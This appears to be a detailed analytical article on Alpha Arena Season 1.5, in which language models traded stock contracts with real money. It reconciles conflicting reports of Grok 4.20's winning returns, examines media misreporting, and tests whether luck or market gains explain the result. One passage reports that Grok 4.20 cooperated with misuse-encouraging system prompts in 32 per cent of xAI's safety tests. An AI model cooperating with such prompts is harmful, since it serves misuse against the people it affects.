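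Even with these rules, contract prices can differ from share prices. Phantom, which offers trade.xyz contracts through its cryptocurrency wallet, says this is normal, especially outside regular trading hours. It probably had little effect on the final standings because the season closed on a Wednesday, when outside prices were available.

### Strengths and gaps of the design

Within each mode, as in the first season, Nof1 gave all the models the same money, contracts, period, instructions and data sources. Comparing Grok 4 with Grok 4.20 is especially useful because they are two generations from one company, tested under the same conditions. But outsiders could not test the Mystery Model because xAI had not released it. According to Sina, Nof1 published the prompts, reasoning and orders so others could study how each account reached its result.

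The modes also allow the same model to be compared under different rules. This improves on the first season, which had one prompt, but most of the modes changed several things at once. If a model lost less in Monk Mode, the cause could be the stop loss, the pressure to trade less or the general emphasis on survival. Situational Awareness combined information about rivals with a new goal. To separate the two effects, Nof1 would have needed one group of accounts that saw the rankings but still aimed for profit, and another that aimed for first place without seeing them. Max Leverage is simpler because it changed mainly one rule, although each model could offset the change by betting less.

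The most serious gap is that Nof1 ran each model only once in each mode, so a mode's effect on a particular model cannot be distinguished from luck. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and one early difference can lead two accounts to make different trades from then on. Memory probably makes this worse, since a model that learns from its own trades would soon be working from different information in each run. The four accounts of one model are not repeated runs, because their rules differed, and they are not independent, because they traded the same few stocks in the same two weeks.

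Nof1 could have used the same $320,000 to run repeats, with either four copies of every model in New Baseline alone or four copies in every mode with $2,500 each. If the four copies of one model had finished as far apart as the eight models did, the ranking would have meant little. But repeats would have made the contest less varied to watch, and Nof1 wanted an audience.

Another problem is that the leaderboard's Aggregate Index averages a model's results equally over the four modes, which gives the most influence to the mode with the largest swings. In ForkLog's opening-day figures, Gemini led with an average profit of just over $500 per account, and $436 of that average came from its Max Leverage account, which was up $1,743. Under the rules of Struct's prediction market on the contest, *Will xAI's Grok 4 win the Alpha Arena Season 1.5 competition*, the winner is the model with the highest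 account value on the leaderboard.

Nof1 also ran no buy-and-hold account, which would have bought the stocks at the start and kept them, and no random trader, so the season had no direct check on market exposure or luck. Anyone with the price records can still calculate what buying and holding would have earned, at any level of leverage, and simulate random traders as Ross did for the first season. The lack of repeat runs is harder to fix, because running Grok 4.20 again over the same two weeks would risk lookahead bias. Sina reports that Nof1 plans to use longer test periods in later experiments and to add buy-and-hold strategies and simple momentum strategies, which buy what has recently risen.

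Comparisons between the seasons are weaker still. GPT-5.1 did much better in its season than GPT-5 had in its own, and the Limitless hosts suggested that OpenAI had improved its model's trading. But Nof1 had also changed the assets, prompt and data, and no mode kept the old setup. Even for the four models that took part in both seasons, a change in results could come from any of these differences or from different market conditions in the two fortnights.

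## Two weeks of trading and the final standings, 20 November to 3 December 2025

Grok 4.20 won Season 1.5 with an average gain of 12.11 per cent across its four accounts, according to Aigazine, a technology news site. The contest's 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, or some $107,000, and only six made a profit, according to a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor (2026) reprinted. Grok 4.20 did best in Situational Awareness, the mode that let models see how their rivals were doing. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen3-Max made 1,418 under the same prompt.

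The season closed on 3 December, but the accounts kept trading until about 12 December. Their values changed quickly; DeepSeek's Monk Mode account lost 9 per cent in its last two days. Several results published as final come from the later date, probably including Bloomberg's count of six profitable accounts.

### Account values when trading stopped

The longest list of results is in an Aigazine article by Smith about a leaderboard on which Grok 4.20's Situational Awareness account held $13,459. Smith gives returns for ten accounts but no date. Seven of the accounts were in New Baseline or Monk Mode, and their returns, once rounded, all match the total profits and losses in Lu's school paper, which uses account data from the tracking site Coinglass. For instance, Grok 4.20's Monk Mode account was up 3.66 per cent on the leaderboard and $366.37 in Lu's data. Lu's totals differ from the account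 values for 10 December, and the data end on 12 December, so the leaderboard dates from about then.

Two trades suggest that Nof1 closed the accounts that day. In New Baseline, DeepSeek sold $28,040 of the index contract and Grok 4.20 sold $41,360 of Microsoft within 76 seconds of each other. Lu thinks DeepSeek was trying to avoid a later price fall and leaves open whether Grok's sale was luck or long-term planning. A general shutdown would explain the timing better.

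The table combines the two sources. The last column, from Smith's article, gives each model's average account value after about eight more days of trading.

| Model | New Baseline, c. 12 Dec | Monk Mode, c. 12 Dec | Situational Awareness, c. 12 Dec | Max Leverage, c. 12 Dec | Average, c. 11 Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | $10,048 | $10,366 | $13,459 | $10,193 | $11,139 |
| GPT-5.1 | $8,041 | $8,748 | loss | $10,888 | $8,912 |
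| Kimi K2 Thinking | $4,235 | $8,955 | loss | loss | $6,382 |
| Qwen3-Max | $5,863 | $9,321 | loss | loss | $5,953 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $4,947 | $10,730 | loss | loss | $5,940 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $4,575 | $8,085 | loss | loss | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $3,506 | $8,906 | loss | loss | – |
| Grok 4 | loss | loss | loss | loss | – |

Six accounts in the table are above $10,000, which matches Bloomberg's count, so the accounts marked "loss" must have finished below their starting money. If Bloomberg's total also belongs to this date, those fifteen accounts lost about half their money on average. DeepSeek's averages are consistent with losses of that size. Its four accounts held about $23,760 in total, including $15,677 in New Baseline and Monk Mode. The other two therefore held roughly $8,100, having started with $20,000 between them.

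Grok 4.20 led in New Baseline and Situational Awareness, DeepSeek in Monk Mode, and GPT-5.1 in Max Leverage. Grok's overall lead depended heavily on its Situational Awareness account, which earned $3,459 of the model's $4,066 total profit, or 85 per cent. Its other three accounts gained 2 per cent on average, but no other model had a positive overall average.

### The accounts on 3 December

For the official close, Lu's paper has values for just four of the 32 accounts, as part of a series of weekly readings.

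| Account | 19 November | 26 November | 3 December | 10 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, New Baseline | $10,409 | $9,521 | $11,220 | $10,314 |
| Grok 4.20, Monk Mode | $10,006 | $9,657 | $9,946 | $10,582 |
| DeepSeek, New Baseline | $10,291 | $8,420 | $7,890 | $5,880 |
| DeepSeek, Monk Mode | $10,661 | $11,330 | $11,890 | $11,790 |

Halfway through the season, both of these Grok 4.20 accounts were losing money. The New Baseline account gained 17.8 per cent in the final week, then lost most of its profit after the close. DeepSeek's Monk Mode account was ahead of Grok's in every reading. The Limitless hosts' statement that Grok won all four competitions is therefore wrong for Monk Mode at the close, and for two of the four modes on 12 December.

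### Which figure belongs to Grok 4.20's best account

Published values for the Situational Awareness account range from $13,459, which dates from about 12 December, to $16,968. Dudov, writing for Aigazine, links $14,673 to the final leaderboard of the contest, which closed on 3 December. One of the Limitless hosts calls $16,656 the value at the end of the season. Voloskovets and Ullah, who also wrote for Aigazine, give no dates for their values.

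The average return provides a way to test the values proposed for Situational Awareness. A gain of 12.11 per cent means that Grok 4.20's four accounts held 4 × $11,211 = $44,844 in total. On 3 December, New Baseline and Monk Mode held $21,166 of that, leaving $23,678 for Situational Awareness and Max Leverage. Each value proposed for Situational Awareness therefore implies a value for Max Leverage.

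| Situational Awareness | Source | Max Leverage implied for 3 December | Could it be the closing value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13,459 | Smith | $10,219 | No, it dates from about 12 December |
| $14,673 | Dudov | $9,005 | Yes |
| $16,171 | Voloskovets | $7,507 | Not with an average gain of 12.11% |
| $16,656 | Limitless | $7,022 | Unlikely |
| $16,968 | Ullah | $6,710 | Not with an average gain of 12.11% |

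Voloskovets reports that Grok's accounts ranked first, fourth, fifth and seventh. But with $7,507, Grok's Max Leverage account could have ranked eighth at best. Seven accounts would have been ahead of it: Grok's other three, the DeepSeek, GPT-5.1 and Gemini accounts on the same leaderboard, and DeepSeek's New Baseline account at $7,890.

Ullah's leaderboard lists a second Grok account at $12,456. On 3 December that account could only have been Max Leverage, because Lu's data show lower values for the other two. The four accounts would then have gained an average of 26 per cent, more than twice the reported figure.

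The Limitless figure is harder to rule out, but a 30 per cent loss in Max Leverage fits poorly with the hosts' view that Grok came top in every mode. They also saw GPT-5.1 in profit in New Baseline, where it was down 20 per cent by 12 December, so their leaderboard was from an earlier day. The three highest figures most likely come from the days just after the close, when the leaderboard was still changing and people already knew that the Mystery Model was Grok 4.20.

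Dudov's $14,673 is therefore the best candidate for the 3 December figure. If it is correct, Grok's Max Leverage account was down about 10 per cent at the close and its Monk Mode account was down slightly, so nearly all the winning margin came from Situational Awareness.

This depends on the 12.11 per cent being right, and one coincidence counts against it. Voloskovets puts DeepSeek's best account at $12,890, exactly $1,000 more than Lu's figure for DeepSeek's Monk Mode account on 3 December. Lu's tables contain other copying errors, and if the $1,000 difference is another, the rest of Voloskovets's leaderboard fits 3 December well. Grok's New Baseline account, at $11,220, would rank fourth, and its Monk Mode account, at $9,946, would rank seventh, just behind Gemini's $10,503. Grok's Max Leverage account would then have to be between $10,503 and $11,220, which makes the average gain about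 20 per cent.

Several published results link 12.11 per cent to the two-week season, and none gives Grok an average near 20 per cent. That makes $14,673 more likely than $16,171, but only a dated copy of Nof1's leaderboard from 3 December would settle it.

### The average over four accounts

The figures for Grok 4.20's average are closer together, and their different dates can explain the gaps. The figure of 12.11 per cent, or $11,211, is from the close. Smith gives $11,139 for about eight days later. The four returns on the last leaderboard average 10.17 per cent, or $11,017.

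Gairola's $11,060 is between these last two. The screenshot it is based on showed Grok in four of the top six places, as did the leaderboard from about 12 December, so this figure too probably comes from the end of the extra trading. The "10%–12%" in the same article seems to cover both the later average and the official one.

Some reports confuse the four-account average with the return of the best account. Bazir writes that the Situational Awareness account rose from about 12 per cent to nearly 35 per cent in ten days. More likely, the 12 per cent was the four-account average on 3 December and the 35 per cent was the single account's return nine days later. Sina correctly separates the two measures but gives 34.59 and 12.11 per cent as results of the same season, without noting that they come from different dates.

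### The only model in profit

Gairola and Aigazine both report that Grok 4.20 was the only model to make a profit. The account data from about 12 December support this for the models' average results. Claude, Gemini, Kimi, Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 had no profitable account. GPT-5.1 made $888 in Max Leverage but lost $1,959 in New Baseline alone, and DeepSeek made $730 in Monk Mode but lost $5,053 in New Baseline.

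The evidence for 3 December is weaker, mainly because of GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's accounts ranged from $8,774 to $12,201 on Ullah's undated leaderboard, so their average could have been above $10,000 at some point. The claim about the close therefore depends on reports of the leaderboard and can't be checked account by account.

The claim is false for individual accounts on both dates. At the close, DeepSeek had made $1,890 in Monk Mode, while Grok 4.20 had lost $54. By 12 December, DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 each had one account in profit, and those two accounts were ahead of three of Grok's four. Smith's statement that Grok made money in all four modes is true for 12 December but not for the close.

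### How the prediction market defined the winner

Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, had markets on both the winner and the loser. Under the rules that Struct reproduces, the winner was the model with the "highest account value" on Nof1's leaderboard at the close, but a later passage refers to each model's total account value. These measures differ because each model had four accounts. Grok 4.20 had both the best single account and the best published average, so the ambiguity did not affect first place. A tie would have been decided by the higher share of winning trades, and then by alphabetical order of company.

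Each model had its own yes-or-no option. Orrery, a site that archives Polymarket's records, lists the option on xAI's Grok 4 as resolved to No. This is consistent with Grok 4.20's win, because Grok 4 was an older model that competed separately, but it doesn't show which option paid out. Traders had already given Grok 4 almost no chance. In the last trades that Struct lists, a share that would pay $1 if Grok 4 won sold for 0.1 to 0.3 cents.

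The other market was a bet on whether Grok 4 would finish with the lowest total account value. It resolved to Yes, according to Orrery's *Will xAI’s Grok 4 lose the Alpha Arena Season 1.5 competition?*, so Grok 4 finished last. The Limitless hosts also call Grok 4 the worst model overall. The rules allowed the market to resolve early if Grok 4 was the first model to run out of money, so the result doesn't show how much it had left. xAI's two entries therefore finished first and last, with the same prompts and data in each mode.

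### What the fees and Monk Mode changed

All seven models for which Lu gives figures did better in Monk Mode than in New Baseline. Their New Baseline accounts lost 41 per cent of their combined money by about 12 December, and their Monk Mode accounts lost 7 per cent. Adding the fees back to each result separates the cost of trading from the gains or losses on the trades.

| Model | New Baseline result | New Baseline before fees | Monk Mode result | Monk Mode before fees |
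|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | +$1,014 | +$366 | +$664 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,053 | −$1,252 | −$723 |
| Qwen3-Max | −$4,137 | −$2,838 | −$679 | −$97 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | −$5,053 | −$3,748 | +$730 | +$2,652 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$3,339 | −$1,915 | −$1,552 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −$5,765 | −$3,652 | −$1,045 | +$786 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$4,618 | −$1,094 | −$27 |
| All seven | −$28,786 | −$18,234 | −$4,888 | +$1,704 |

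In New Baseline, the trades lost $18,234 before fees, and fees made up 37 per cent of the combined loss. In Monk Mode, fees turned a small trading profit into a loss, most clearly in Kimi's account, which made $786 on its trades and paid $1,830 in fees.

The seven models were $23,898 better off in Monk Mode. Lower fees explain $3,960 of this, about a sixth, and the rest came from the trades. The leverage setting can't explain much of the difference, because most of the models used about the same average leverage in both modes. DeepSeek averaged 9.4x leverage in each but finished with $4,947 in one and $10,730 in the other.

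Average leverage does not measure how much of an account was at risk, since a model can keep most of its money in cash. The few trades in Lu's paper suggest that Grok 4.20 did something like this in Monk Mode. Its trades there on 21 November included about $5,160 in Palantir, $5,170 in Nvidia and $10,330 in Alphabet, each worth half or all of the account's value. In New Baseline, its last Microsoft position was about four times the account's value. If the other models also took smaller positions in Monk Mode, this would help explain why they lost less, although Lu's totals do not include position sizes.

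Grok was an exception to the pattern that caution helped. Before fees, it made about $350 more in New Baseline than in Monk Mode. Its Monk Mode account came out ahead only because Grok paid $668 less in fees there, and on 3 December its New Baseline account was still $1,274 ahead.

In a small Monk Mode trade on 8 December, Grok 4.20 shorted 11.65 Tesla contracts at $448.62 and closed the position 28 minutes later at $449.10. It lost $5.59 on the price, and fees on the two orders would have added $4.71 to the loss at Hyperliquid's basic rate.

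The fee totals imply heavy trading. Kimi paid $2,114 in fees in New Baseline, the most of any account in Lu's data. At the usual 0.09 per cent rate for stock contracts, that corresponds to $2.3 million of trading from a $10,000 stake. If the discount for new markets applied, the trading volume was ten times as high.

### Frequent traders and trading styles

If Bloomberg's two trade counts both cover the official two weeks, Grok 4.20 made about 11 trades a day in Situational Awareness and Qwen3-Max about 101. This difference doesn't establish that Grok won because it traded less. Sina points out that the contest also can't show whether Grok traded less because it could see its rivals or because of market conditions. Grok's fees were also the second lowest in New Baseline and the lowest in Monk Mode, where it couldn't see the rankings, so trading less was probably more of a general tendency.

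Trading less was associated with better results in New Baseline. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.20 paid the least in fees and had the two best results, while Claude, Gemini and Kimi paid the most and had the three worst. In Monk Mode, what the models bought and sold mattered more than how often they traded. DeepSeek paid the highest fees of the seven and made the largest profit, while Claude paid the second lowest and lost the most.

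Azhang told Bloomberg that the models mistime trades, get position sizes wrong and trade too often. Lu's figures support the last claim, and the losses before fees show that the models also had trouble choosing or timing positions.

Azhang also described Claude as mostly betting on rising prices, Gemini as readily taking short positions, and Qwen as taking risks with high leverage. Nof1 had reported much the same in the cryptocurrency season about Claude, the previous version of Gemini and Qwen's large positions, so these habits seem to have carried over to a different market. Qwen's high leverage is less clear in Lu's data, where its averages of 8.6 in New Baseline and 7.1 in Monk Mode were below those of most other models. Azhang may have meant the other two modes or the size of Qwen's positions.

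The Limitless hosts, who read the models' public notes, thought Gemini behaved most like an amateur investor, switching from short to long positions after a loss. One of its notes describes a more orderly trade, in which it bought Nvidia to profit from a possible breakout, with a target of $189 and a stop just below $180. The account records fit the hosts' description better than they fit the note. Gemini led the contest on the first day, but its New Baseline account ended with the largest loss of any in Lu's data.

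## How the winner was named and the result reported, December 2025 to February 2026

X users noticed an unfamiliar entry, the Mystery Model, climbing the Alpha Arena leaderboard and soon suspected that it was Grok 4.20, according to Gizbot's *After Murmurs Around ChatGPT 5.2*. Musk later confirmed the model's identity.

The best dated report of Musk's confirmation is *2025-12-06 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2025), a digest on a site for programmers, published three days after the official close. Wes Roth had published a video about a "mystery AI model", which Musk identified as an experimental Grok 4.20. The digest does not mention Alpha Arena, so the link to the contest rests on the matching name and timing. Two days later, *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks* (Çelebi, 2025) treated the identification as settled, while *Elon Musk confirms Grok 4.20 AI model coming in weeks* (Nigam,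 2025) still referred to a model "presumed to be Grok 4.20".

On 7 December Musk posted that Grok 4.20 was "coming out in 3 or 4 weeks", which meant between 28 December and 4 January. xAI missed that window by more than six weeks. In the meantime the trading result was one of the few public clues to what the model could do. Among journalists, Çelebi took the 12 per cent profit as a sign of superior reasoning, and Nigam expected major upgrades in financial analysis. xAI had published no technical details that could support either conclusion.

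### Virtual money or live trading

The December articles by Çelebi, Nigam and Gizbot wrongly call the contest a stock-trading simulation, and Nigam and Gizbot add that each model received a "virtual" $10,000. The money was real, as it had been in the first season. *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* (blocmates, 2025) reported that each model in that season had "$10,000 in real capital".

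The mistake probably spread from one article to another. Çelebi and Nigam both convert the $10,000 into 900,000 rupees, though only Nigam's article has a New Delhi dateline. All three articles also mention that Grok 4.1 Fast, another xAI model, had processed 1.16 trillion tokens in a week on the platform OpenRouter, and none names Nof1 as the organiser. ChainCatcher's *Musk* also calls the contest a simulation. The articles may all go back to one source, so they do little to corroborate one another.

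The confusion may have begun with perpetual futures. Çelebi writes that prices in the simulation "mirror actual market data", and the prices of these contracts do too. But simulated orders are easier to fill, so the word "simulation" made Grok 4.20's result look easier to achieve than it was.

Gairola described the contest in January as live stock trading, which was closer to the truth, though the models owned no shares.

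ChainCatcher gives Grok 4.20's average return as 12.11 per cent and its highest as 47 per cent. A 47 per cent gain fits the $14,673 that Dudov linked to the final leaderboard, but none of the other values published for the best account.

### An old result in new headlines

On 15 January 2026, an X account called X Freeze posted a leaderboard and wrote that Grok 4.20 had "just dominated" the season and was "making real money in live markets." The season had closed six weeks earlier, and the accounts had probably not traded for about five weeks. X Freeze also presented the Mystery Model's identity as news, 40 days after Dan had reported it.

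Musk shared the post the same day and commented, "Ok, I think I see a way to pay for all those GPUs." GPUs are the processors AI companies use to train and run their models. Grok 4.20's four accounts had made about $4,000 in total by the time trading stopped.

Gairola's article appeared early the next morning on Benzinga, a financial news site. It called the result an early win for "real-world AI monetization" and linked Musk's joke to the billions of dollars companies spend on computing. The article gives the dates of the two posts but not of the contest, so a reader could easily assume the contest had just finished. According to a notice at the end, Benzinga produced the text partly with AI tools and had editors review it.

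The reported figures also changed. December reports usually gave a 12 per cent profit, while X Freeze gave a figure of $11,060, probably from a later reading. Someone who read about a simulation in December and live trading in January, with different results, could reasonably have thought they were two separate successes.

When the public beta began in February, Aigazine repeated the December result as "early results", though it said the result was from December. Voloskovets, writing for the same site, presented another set of standings as the platform's "latest results".

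| Published | Source | Result | Description of the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | Çelebi | 12% | Simulation |
| 8 December 2025 | Nigam | 12% | Simulation with virtual money |
| 16 January 2026 | Gairola | $11,060, or 10–12% | Live stock trading |
| February 2026 | Aigazine | 12.11% | Live stock trading in December 2025 |

Later coverage repeated the result without any new trading to support it, and omitted some of the context. Gairola reports that "Grok variants" held four of the top six places, but these were the four accounts of a single model. The article does not mention that xAI's other entry, Grok 4, finished last. Gairola also suggests that success in all four modes showed that the performance did not depend on a single strategy, which is hard to defend when one account earned 85 per cent of the profit.

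### What xAI released

xAI opened the public beta on 17 February 2026, on its website and in its phone apps, according to the training company Build Fast with AI. The beta came in three versions. One answered directly, one reasoned before answering, and one used several cooperating agents, which are copies or variants of a model that work on the same request and compare results.

Accounts of the beta name four agents. Grok coordinates the work, Harper does research and looks up current facts, and Benjamin handles logic and code. Aigazine says the fourth, Lucas, is in charge of creative output, but Build Fast with AI says its purpose is to disagree with the others. The coding-tool company Verdent notes that the names are widely reported but that xAI had published no formal specification of the agents, which may explain the conflicting descriptions.

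The wider release took until April. Vercel's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* dates the version for software developers to 9 March. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists the direct version as generally available from 7 April and the reasoning version from 14 April, more than four months after the contest closed.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reports the company's own safety tests. Some of them bear on trading, especially the one for overconfidence. xAI asked the models very hard exam questions and had them give a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent with each answer. It sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers:

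calibration error = √(sum over bands of [share of answers in band × (average confidence − accuracy)²])

Grok 4's calibration error was 0.58, which is what a model would score if it were always 80 per cent confident and right 22 per cent of the time. Grok 4.20 scored 0.19 as a single agent and 0.26 with several agents, so its confidence matched its accuracy much more closely than Grok 4's did.

If Nof1 still tied position size to the model's stated confidence, as in the first season, better calibration could have helped Grok 4.20 avoid large bets on weak ideas. That might explain the gap between xAI's two entries. But a model that can tell when an exam answer is doubtful may not be able to tell when a trade is, and in the first season the models' confidence did not predict their results.

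xAI also reports that Grok 4.20 follows system prompts, the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, more closely than earlier versions. The contest offers a small parallel in Monk Mode, where Grok 4.20 cut its leverage more than any other model with published figures. The same trait has a cost. With system prompts that encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 per cent of xAI's test cases, compared with 16 per cent for Grok 4.

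The system card fits poorly with the January publicity. In it, xAI says it does not intend Grok 4.20 for autonomous decision-making in finance without "appropriate human oversight and domain-expert validation", but Alpha Arena tested such decisions without a human in the loop.

Grok 4.20 is no longer xAI's newest model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company, then using the name SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026. By 6 December, its newest text model was Grok 4.7, and Grok 4.8 was still unreleased, according to Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026).

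### The contest version and the released one

No public source identifies the version of Grok 4.20 that traded in Alpha Arena. Musk called the model experimental in early December, more than ten weeks before the beta and four months before general release. In its account of its safety testing, xAI distinguishes the early snapshot it gave to outside evaluators from the final version it deployed, but does not mention Alpha Arena. The contest version was probably earlier than the one released to the public, but it is not known how much they differed.

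It is also unknown whether the contest version used one agent or several. If it used several, they might have rejected some bad trades by checking one another's work, and the comparison with single-model rivals would be less direct. In xAI's tests, the single agent had a lower calibration error than the multi-agent version, so the two can behave differently.

Access to X raises a more serious question about the contest's fairness. Live posts could give a trader news and market mood before they reach ordinary news feeds. The released multi-agent version can search the web and X, according to the developer platform Puter. On xAI's own sites, Grok 4.20 can also analyse videos posted on X.

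There is no evidence that the contest version had such access. The models in each mode had the same data, and web search was only planned for Season 2. A model connected to an outside program normally uses only the tools its operators have enabled. But outsiders could not inspect an unreleased model or the service behind it, so they have to trust Nof1 and xAI on this point. Researchers can search the models' published reasoning for information that was not in the prompt.

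Grok 4 finished last, so being an xAI model was not enough to win. That does not rule out special access for Grok 4.20, because xAI could have connected the two models to different tools.

### Unreleased models in public rankings

Developers often enter models in public rankings under invented names before release. The best evidence on the practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a site unrelated to Alpha Arena where users send a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a formula that also takes account of the strength of each opponent:

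chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means that voters should prefer the higher-ranked model about 64 per cent of the time.

Anonymous testing lets developers learn how people respond to a model before they release it, and it prevents voters from favouring a familiar brand. The second benefit hardly applies to Alpha Arena, where the exchange calculates the profits and nobody votes.

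If a developer privately tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to make the model look better than it is, because scores depend partly on luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let some companies do this. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, as well as 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and 1 from xAI.

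The researchers then tried it themselves by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, but a developer free to publish the higher score would still have gained four places without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

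Their simulations are harder to interpret because one passage of the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. The experiment is better evidence that the advantage exists, but it used two pairs of models, too few to show much about its usual size. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and the rules they propose would apply to Cohere too. Companies could not withdraw scores after submission, and they would face a public limit on the number of private versions, for example three at a time.

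Singh and colleagues also found that the leaderboard version of a model was not guaranteed to be the one customers could later use. Anonymous testing has continued, and in February 2026 Aigazine reported two pairs of unnamed models in the chatbot rankings, apparently from Alibaba and ByteDance.

There is no evidence that xAI entered several hidden versions in Season 1.5 and published only the best one. The contest had one Mystery Model, whose four accounts all appeared on the leaderboard, and Grok 4 competed under its own name. xAI could have compared several versions privately before choosing its entrant, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

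Anonymity gave xAI a milder advantage. According to the dated reports, Musk confirmed the model's identity after the contest closed, when it had already won. If it had lost, the result would have stayed on the leaderboard, but xAI could have chosen not to identify the model as its own. Over many contests, that choice would let developers be publicly linked to their wins but not their losses. Naming the model in advance, even in a sealed statement held by Nof1, would have removed that option.

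The people who run a ranking can also check a formerly anonymous model by testing it again. The project behind Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, did this in its tests of coding models in September 2026. When an entry called ox-alpha turned out to be GLM 5.3 Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai, Ruby on Rails (2026) reran all 63 attempts under the real name and got matching results. A contest on live markets can't be rerun this way.

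## Whether two weeks of returns can show skill

Nobody can rerun Season 1.5, so the case for Grok 4.20's skill rests on one short set of results. At the close on 3 December 2025, its four accounts were up 12.11 per cent on average, and its best account probably held $14,673. Luck, a rising market and low trading costs could each have produced part of that gain. How much each could have added depends heavily on how much money the models had at risk, which the published data only partly show.

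### What luck alone would produce

Take a trader with no skill who holds positions worth nine times the account, close to the average leverage of most models in New Baseline. If the market typically moves 1.2 per cent a day, the account typically moves 9 × 1.2 = 10.8 per cent. When each day's move is independent of the last, variability grows with the square root of time. Over ten trading days the standard deviation is therefore

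10.8% × √10 = 34%

and about a third of such traders would gain or lose more than that by chance. The US market was open on only nine days, which gives 32 per cent, though the contracts also traded at weekends.

Headlines report the best result, so the fair comparison is with the luckiest of many unskilled traders. If returns follow a normal distribution, the best of 32 independent accounts is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight is 1.42. At nine times leverage, the luckiest of 32 traders would gain about 71 per cent before costs and finish with $17,100. Grok's best account gained 47 per cent, and even its highest published value, $16,968, is slightly below $17,100.

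Fees lower the average return. The 14 accounts for which Lu gives totals had paid an average of $1,225 in fees by 12 December. If the fees were spread evenly over the month from 12 November, each account paid about $570 during the official two weeks, or 6 per cent of the stake. This lowers the expected best result to a gain of 65 per cent.

The assumption about position size is weak because average leverage leaves out money held in cash. Grok 4.20's last Microsoft position was only about four times the value of its account. The table shows the same calculation for smaller positions.

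| Positions relative to account | Two-week standard deviation | Expected best of 32, after fees | Chance that the best of 32 reaches $14,673 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 34% | +65% | 87% |
| 6 times | 23% | +41% | 29% |
| 4 times | 15% | +26% | 1% |

The same result is ordinary in the first row and very surprising in the last. Lu's weekly values for Grok's New Baseline account point towards the last row. Their standard deviation is 12.5 per cent, which corresponds to positions of about 4.6 times the account, although four readings are very few for such an estimate. But the best account was in Situational Awareness, where the goal of finishing first encouraged larger bets, and Lu gives no figures for that mode. Large lucky gains are also more likely than the table implies because real markets produce extreme moves more often than a normal distribution does. Links between the accounts reduce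 the chance that at least one has such a gain. If the eight models count as only eight independent traders, the 87 per cent in the first row falls to 40.

Grok's average gain is easier to explain by luck. The average of four accounts varies half as much as a single account if the four are independent, and just as much if they move in step. With positions worth nine times the account, the luckiest of eight unskilled models would therefore gain between 19 and 43 per cent after fees, which is more than Grok's 12 per cent. With positions worth four times the account, it would gain between 5 and 16 per cent, a range that includes Grok's result.

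High leverage also tends to produce a few winners among many losers. An account that gains 10.8 per cent one day and loses 10.8 per cent the next ends up 1.2 per cent down. An unskilled trader who resets positions to nine times the account's value every day would typically lose about 6 per cent over ten days, even with no fees. Across many such traders, a few large gains balance these losses.

### What holding the index would have earned

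The S&P 500 rose 3.3 per cent between the openings on 19 November and 3 December, so an index position nine times the size of the account would have earned about 30 per cent of the account's value before costs. The index rose 3.1 per cent between the two days' closes, from 6,642.16 (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 11/19/2025*, 2025) to 6,849.72 (Associated Press report for 3 December).

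The index contract the models traded tracked the Nasdaq-100, which usually moves closely with the broader Nasdaq Composite. The table shows an account that bought nine times its value in the Composite at the close on 19 November and then made no further trades. The later values come from the Associated Press, Dow Jones' *NASDAQ Composite Falls 0.38% to 23275.92* (2025) and *NASDAQ Composite Index (NASDAQCOM)* (2025) in FRED, the US central bank's economic database.

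| Date | Nasdaq Composite, close | Change since 19 November | Account, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | 22,564.23 | – | $10,000 |
| 20 November | 22,078.05 | −2.2% | $8,061 |
| 28 November | 23,365.68 | +3.6% | $13,197 |
| 1 December | 23,275.92 | +3.2% | $12,839 |
| 3 December | 23,454.09 | +3.9% | $13,549 |
| 12 December | 23,195.17 | +2.8% | $12,517 |

The first two days were the riskiest. On 20 November the Nasdaq-100 swung from a gain of 2 per cent to a loss of 2.4 per cent after Nvidia's results, as Menton and Morgan of Bloomberg reported in *US stocks slump anew after Nvidia results fail to quiet AI angst*. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025) put the gap between the Nasdaq Composite's high and low that day at 4.9 percentage points, the widest since April. On 21 November, S&P 500 futures fell to 6,525 before recovering to about 6,625, according to the exchange operator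 CME Group (2025). The Composite rose on each of the five trading days from 21 November.

A position of nine times the account would have survived this. If the index contract allowed leverage of up to 20 times, the exchange would have liquidated the position only after a fall of 8.8 per cent. At the usual fee for stock contracts and the standard funding rate, a $90,000 position costs about $165 to open and close and $380 to hold for two weeks. After these costs, the gain would have been about 30 per cent, well over twice Grok's average. On the same assumptions, an index position of 3.6 times the account would have matched Grok's average, and one of 14 times would have matched its best account.

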